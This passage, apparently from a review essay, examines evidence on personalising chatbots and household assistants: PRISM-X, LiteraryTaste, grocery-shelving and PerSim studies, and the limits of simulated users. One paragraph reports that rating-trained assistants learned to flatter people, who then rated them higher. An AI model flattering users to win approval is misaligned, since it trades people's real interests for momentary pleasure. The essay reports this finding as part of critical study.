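Another way to check elicited preferences is to have an assistant act on them and let people judge the result. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *PRISM-X* with 530 of the original PRISM participants, who returned in September 2025, about two years after their first ratings. Each person talked to four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which. Most versions used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model.

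| Version | Chosen as best first answer (%) | Rating after the conversation, compared with the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings, with a learned code for each person | 31.8 | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5 | +4.3 |
| Standard model | 22.0 | 0 |
| Given a written description of the person | 17.7 | −3.6 |

Training on everyone's ratings accounted for about three quarters of the improvement in the scores. The personal code added a statistically significant 1.5 points out of 100. When people ranked the versions after talking to them, the difference between the two trained versions was not significant. As in the analysis by Chen and colleagues, most of what the models learned from the ratings was common to many people. But the personal code still improved the scores, even though the ratings were two years old.

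The poor result for written descriptions is weak evidence against giving a current assistant a list of household rules. The versions that used them gave shorter answers, which explained much of their disadvantage, and Kirk and colleagues expect written descriptions to work better with leading models.

The participants' wishes also seemed stable. When they saw what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, and fewer than half used the chance to edit it. But the choice-blindness experiments showed that people often agree with a record of their views when they are shown it. Asking participants to write a new statement before they saw the old one would have been a harder test.

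As a side effect, training on ratings also made the assistant flatter people more, and people rated flattering answers higher. An assistant can therefore get better at predicting choices by learning what pleases someone in the moment. For example, someone might pick a kitchen design in every comparison because it looks lovely in a photo, then find the kitchen tiresome to cook in.

### Sixty readers

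Taste in fiction seems a better place to look for personal differences than general chatbot use. In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 60 people about their reading, then had them choose between 100 pairs of short literary texts. Three people judged each pair, and they agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance (an average kappa of 0.14, where 1 is complete agreement).

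The best program learned from 90 of a person's choices and predicted the other ten with 75.8% accuracy. The study also reports 67.7% accuracy for "collective" preferences, but that figure is for predicting the majority vote of three people, so the eight-point gap does not measure the benefit of personalisation. Measuring that would require testing a pooled baseline on the same individual choices as the personal program.

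The 75.8% is probably too high as well. The researchers tested the program after each of ten rounds of training and kept the best test score. If they did this separately for each set of ten choices, luck could have raised the figure a lot. Guessing all ten choices at random, repeating this ten times and keeping the best score would give 74% on average. Successive rounds of training give similar predictions, so the real inflation must be smaller, but we can't tell by how much. A simpler method without this selection was right about 62% of the time.

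Survey answers helped little. The best program that used them reached 62% to 63%, but it had also learned general tastes from the other readers' choices, and the study doesn't separate the two effects. The survey asked about tastes such as favourite genres and the importance of "rich characters", which may be too general to predict a choice between two 150-word passages. As with chatbots, people's broad descriptions of their taste left out much of what decided particular choices.

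### Why a kitchen may be different

Household preferences, such as whether coffee goes on the same shelf as tea, may be easier to learn because they are more concrete. People also disagree a lot about chores, as Patel and Chernova found when they asked older adults what a robot should do.

Some direct evidence comes from a study of how people organize groceries. In *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects*, Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues (2015) asked 1,284 people whether they would put various pairs of groceries on the same shelf, with "no", "maybe" and "yes" as the possible answers. Their program looked for patterns across people, such as a tendency to group foods by how they are used. After learning 12 answers from a new person, it predicted 64.6% of that person's other answers exactly, compared with 49.8% for predictions based on everyone's average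 answer for each pair.

That 15-point gain is over a hundred times the best personal gain in the PRISM analysis, but the baseline was weak. It predicted the average answer, so if half of people said "yes" and half said "no", it predicted "maybe", which nobody said. Because of this kind of averaging, it correctly predicted only 19% of the "yes" answers. Predicting the most common answer would have been a fairer comparison. The two methods confused "yes" with "no" about equally rarely, in 2.5% and 2.6% of cases. Much of the program's advantage came from distinguishing "maybe" from a firm answer, and some of that advantage could reflect how readily a person says "maybe" about anything.

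In a smaller experiment, 15 people sorted 26 toys into boxes. Abdo and colleagues hid one toy at a time and used the categories of an online toy shop to find similar ones. The program put the hidden toy in the right box 83% of the time, excluding a torch, for which it could make no prediction. A home assistant needs to make such predictions whenever someone buys something new. The participants sorted the toys only once, though, so the experiment can't show whether the predictions would match their later choices.

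Personal information can also be the wrong kind for a particular prediction. In *When to Personalize Household Object Search*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built PerSim, which uses a person's scores on a short personality test to predict which room an object is in. They asked 200 people where they keep 15 common objects and used the answers to train a language model, which then invented two weeks of movements for people with different personalities. On these invented movements, personality information raised accuracy from 47.8% to 61.0% for objects that move around a lot, such as chargers, but made no real difference for objects with a fixed place, such as toothbrushes.

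The 200 people then compared PerSim's predictions with those of a pooled baseline, without knowing which was which. Excluding ties, they chose the personalised prediction 28.4% of the time for fixed objects and 36.3% for movable ones. Personalisation mattered more for movable objects, as the researchers had expected. It had also produced a 13-point gain with simulated residents, but real people usually preferred the pooled prediction for both kinds of object.

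PerSim didn't learn from where a person had already put things, so it only tested personality as a shortcut for predicting placements. Together, the results for groceries, chatbots and household objects suggest that an assistant should look for evidence close to the decision it has to make, such as where a person kept their last charger when it is deciding where to put a new one.

### What simulated users can show

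Researchers have tested many methods for household assistants mainly on simulated users, because this is cheap and they know the right answer. If a simulated user has the written preference "non-dairy milk", the researcher can check whether the assistant found it out, and can repeat the test with a different number of questions. The ADAPT and REVOIR scores come from tests of this kind. A method that can't recover these written preferences is unlikely to find preferences that nobody has put into words.

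How a researcher builds the simulated user still limits what the test shows. In Housekeep, one of the datasets used to test CLIPR, real people had marked acceptable places for objects, and they often disagreed. Hyk and Saisubramanian merged their answers into one consistent user, who preferred to put each object in the kind of place people had accepted most often. A program that used only information about what people in general accept could therefore get a perfect score. This is a reasonable test of whether a method can follow a fixed set of preferences, but it can't show that the method picks up differences between people.

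*Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* describes a tidying test with 30 invented users of ten types, including one that fills every surface with objects. But the test's developers adjusted how many objects the users left unplaced, and they warn against treating the arrangements as validated data on human preferences.

Kirk and colleagues measured how well simulated users can stand in for particular people. GPT-4o simulated each returning participant, using that person's demographics, values and wishes. It ranked the four chatbots in two versions of the test, once after reading the person's real conversations and once after holding its own.

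| | Real people | GPT-4o reading the real conversations | GPT-4o holding its own conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the person's actual favourite (%) | 68.8 | 40.1 | 32.3 |
| Ranked the first chatbot shown as best (%) | 24.1 | 33.8 | 44.9 |
| Ranked the last chatbot shown as best (%) | 28.6 | 15.0 | 7.2 |

Guessing would give 25% in every row. The 68.8% shows how often people's ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite within the same sitting.

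Across all participants, the simulated users gave the four chatbots nearly the same overall scores as real people did, so they may be good enough for detecting large differences between versions. But when GPT-4o read the real conversations, it ranked the pooled version above the personalised one. Real people had slightly favoured the personalised version, so a developer who relied on GPT-4o's ranking would have dropped personalisation.

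The simulated users were also politer than real participants, wrote more polished messages and resembled each other more. They kept to safe subjects such as remote work, while real participants also brought up abortion and recent news. GPT-4o is an old model, and simulators trained specifically to imitate people may do better. A model can also be wrong about people in general. *Too Good to Be Real* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) found that models asked to write more popular answers add more explicit reasoning, while votes on real websites favour emotional and expressive answers.

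Tests with simulated users don't measure how often real people hesitate, make mistakes or change their minds. A researcher can program a simulated user to answer wrongly 15% of the time, but the test then covers only the errors the researcher thought of. Real people make more errors when they like the options about equally, and they leave things out of their corrections. A real person who wants oat milk may also answer "whatever's in the fridge" and be disappointed, while a simulated user with the same preference will usually state it when asked.

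### What a fair test at home would need

None of the household studies cited here tested its predictions in participants' own homes on a later visit. They relied on surveys, online layouts, laboratories and simulations. Part of the reason, according to the PerSim paper, is that recording where people keep things over a long period is invasive and difficult to do on a large scale. The paper calls for longer studies in homes.

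Some existing data could support a better comparison in the meantime. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) describes 432 arrangements of household objects by 72 people, six each on the same furniture. A researcher could train a personal program on five of someone's arrangements and a pooled program on everyone else's, then compare how well the two predict that person's sixth arrangement. This would test predictions for new combinations of objects, but not for a new room or a later date.

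A home study could begin by recording where each household keeps 40 things. The assistant would see where 20 of them are kept and predict where the rest are, including some of a kind it had never seen in that home. Its predictions would be compared with those of a pooled program that uses the same underlying model and floor plan but learns only from other homes. The pooled program would need to represent places by what they are near or used for, because "top-left cupboard" means something different in every kitchen.

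The researchers would return a few weeks later to see where everything was and ask the person to put away some new objects. This would show whether the assistant had learned a lasting habit or only the state of the kitchen on one afternoon. Since several places may suit the same mug, the person should also say whether each predicted place is acceptable, without knowing which program suggested it. In a shared home, each person should answer separately.

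The study would need to be fairly large. Suppose the personal program is right and the pooled one wrong for 15% of objects, and the reverse is true for 10%, so personalisation gains five percentage points. With 20 held-out objects in each of 30 homes, the margin of error would be about four points. With 100 homes, it would be a little over two. The true margins would be wider because objects in the same home aren't independent. Neither study could detect a gain of 0.13 points, but people wouldn't notice a gain that small.
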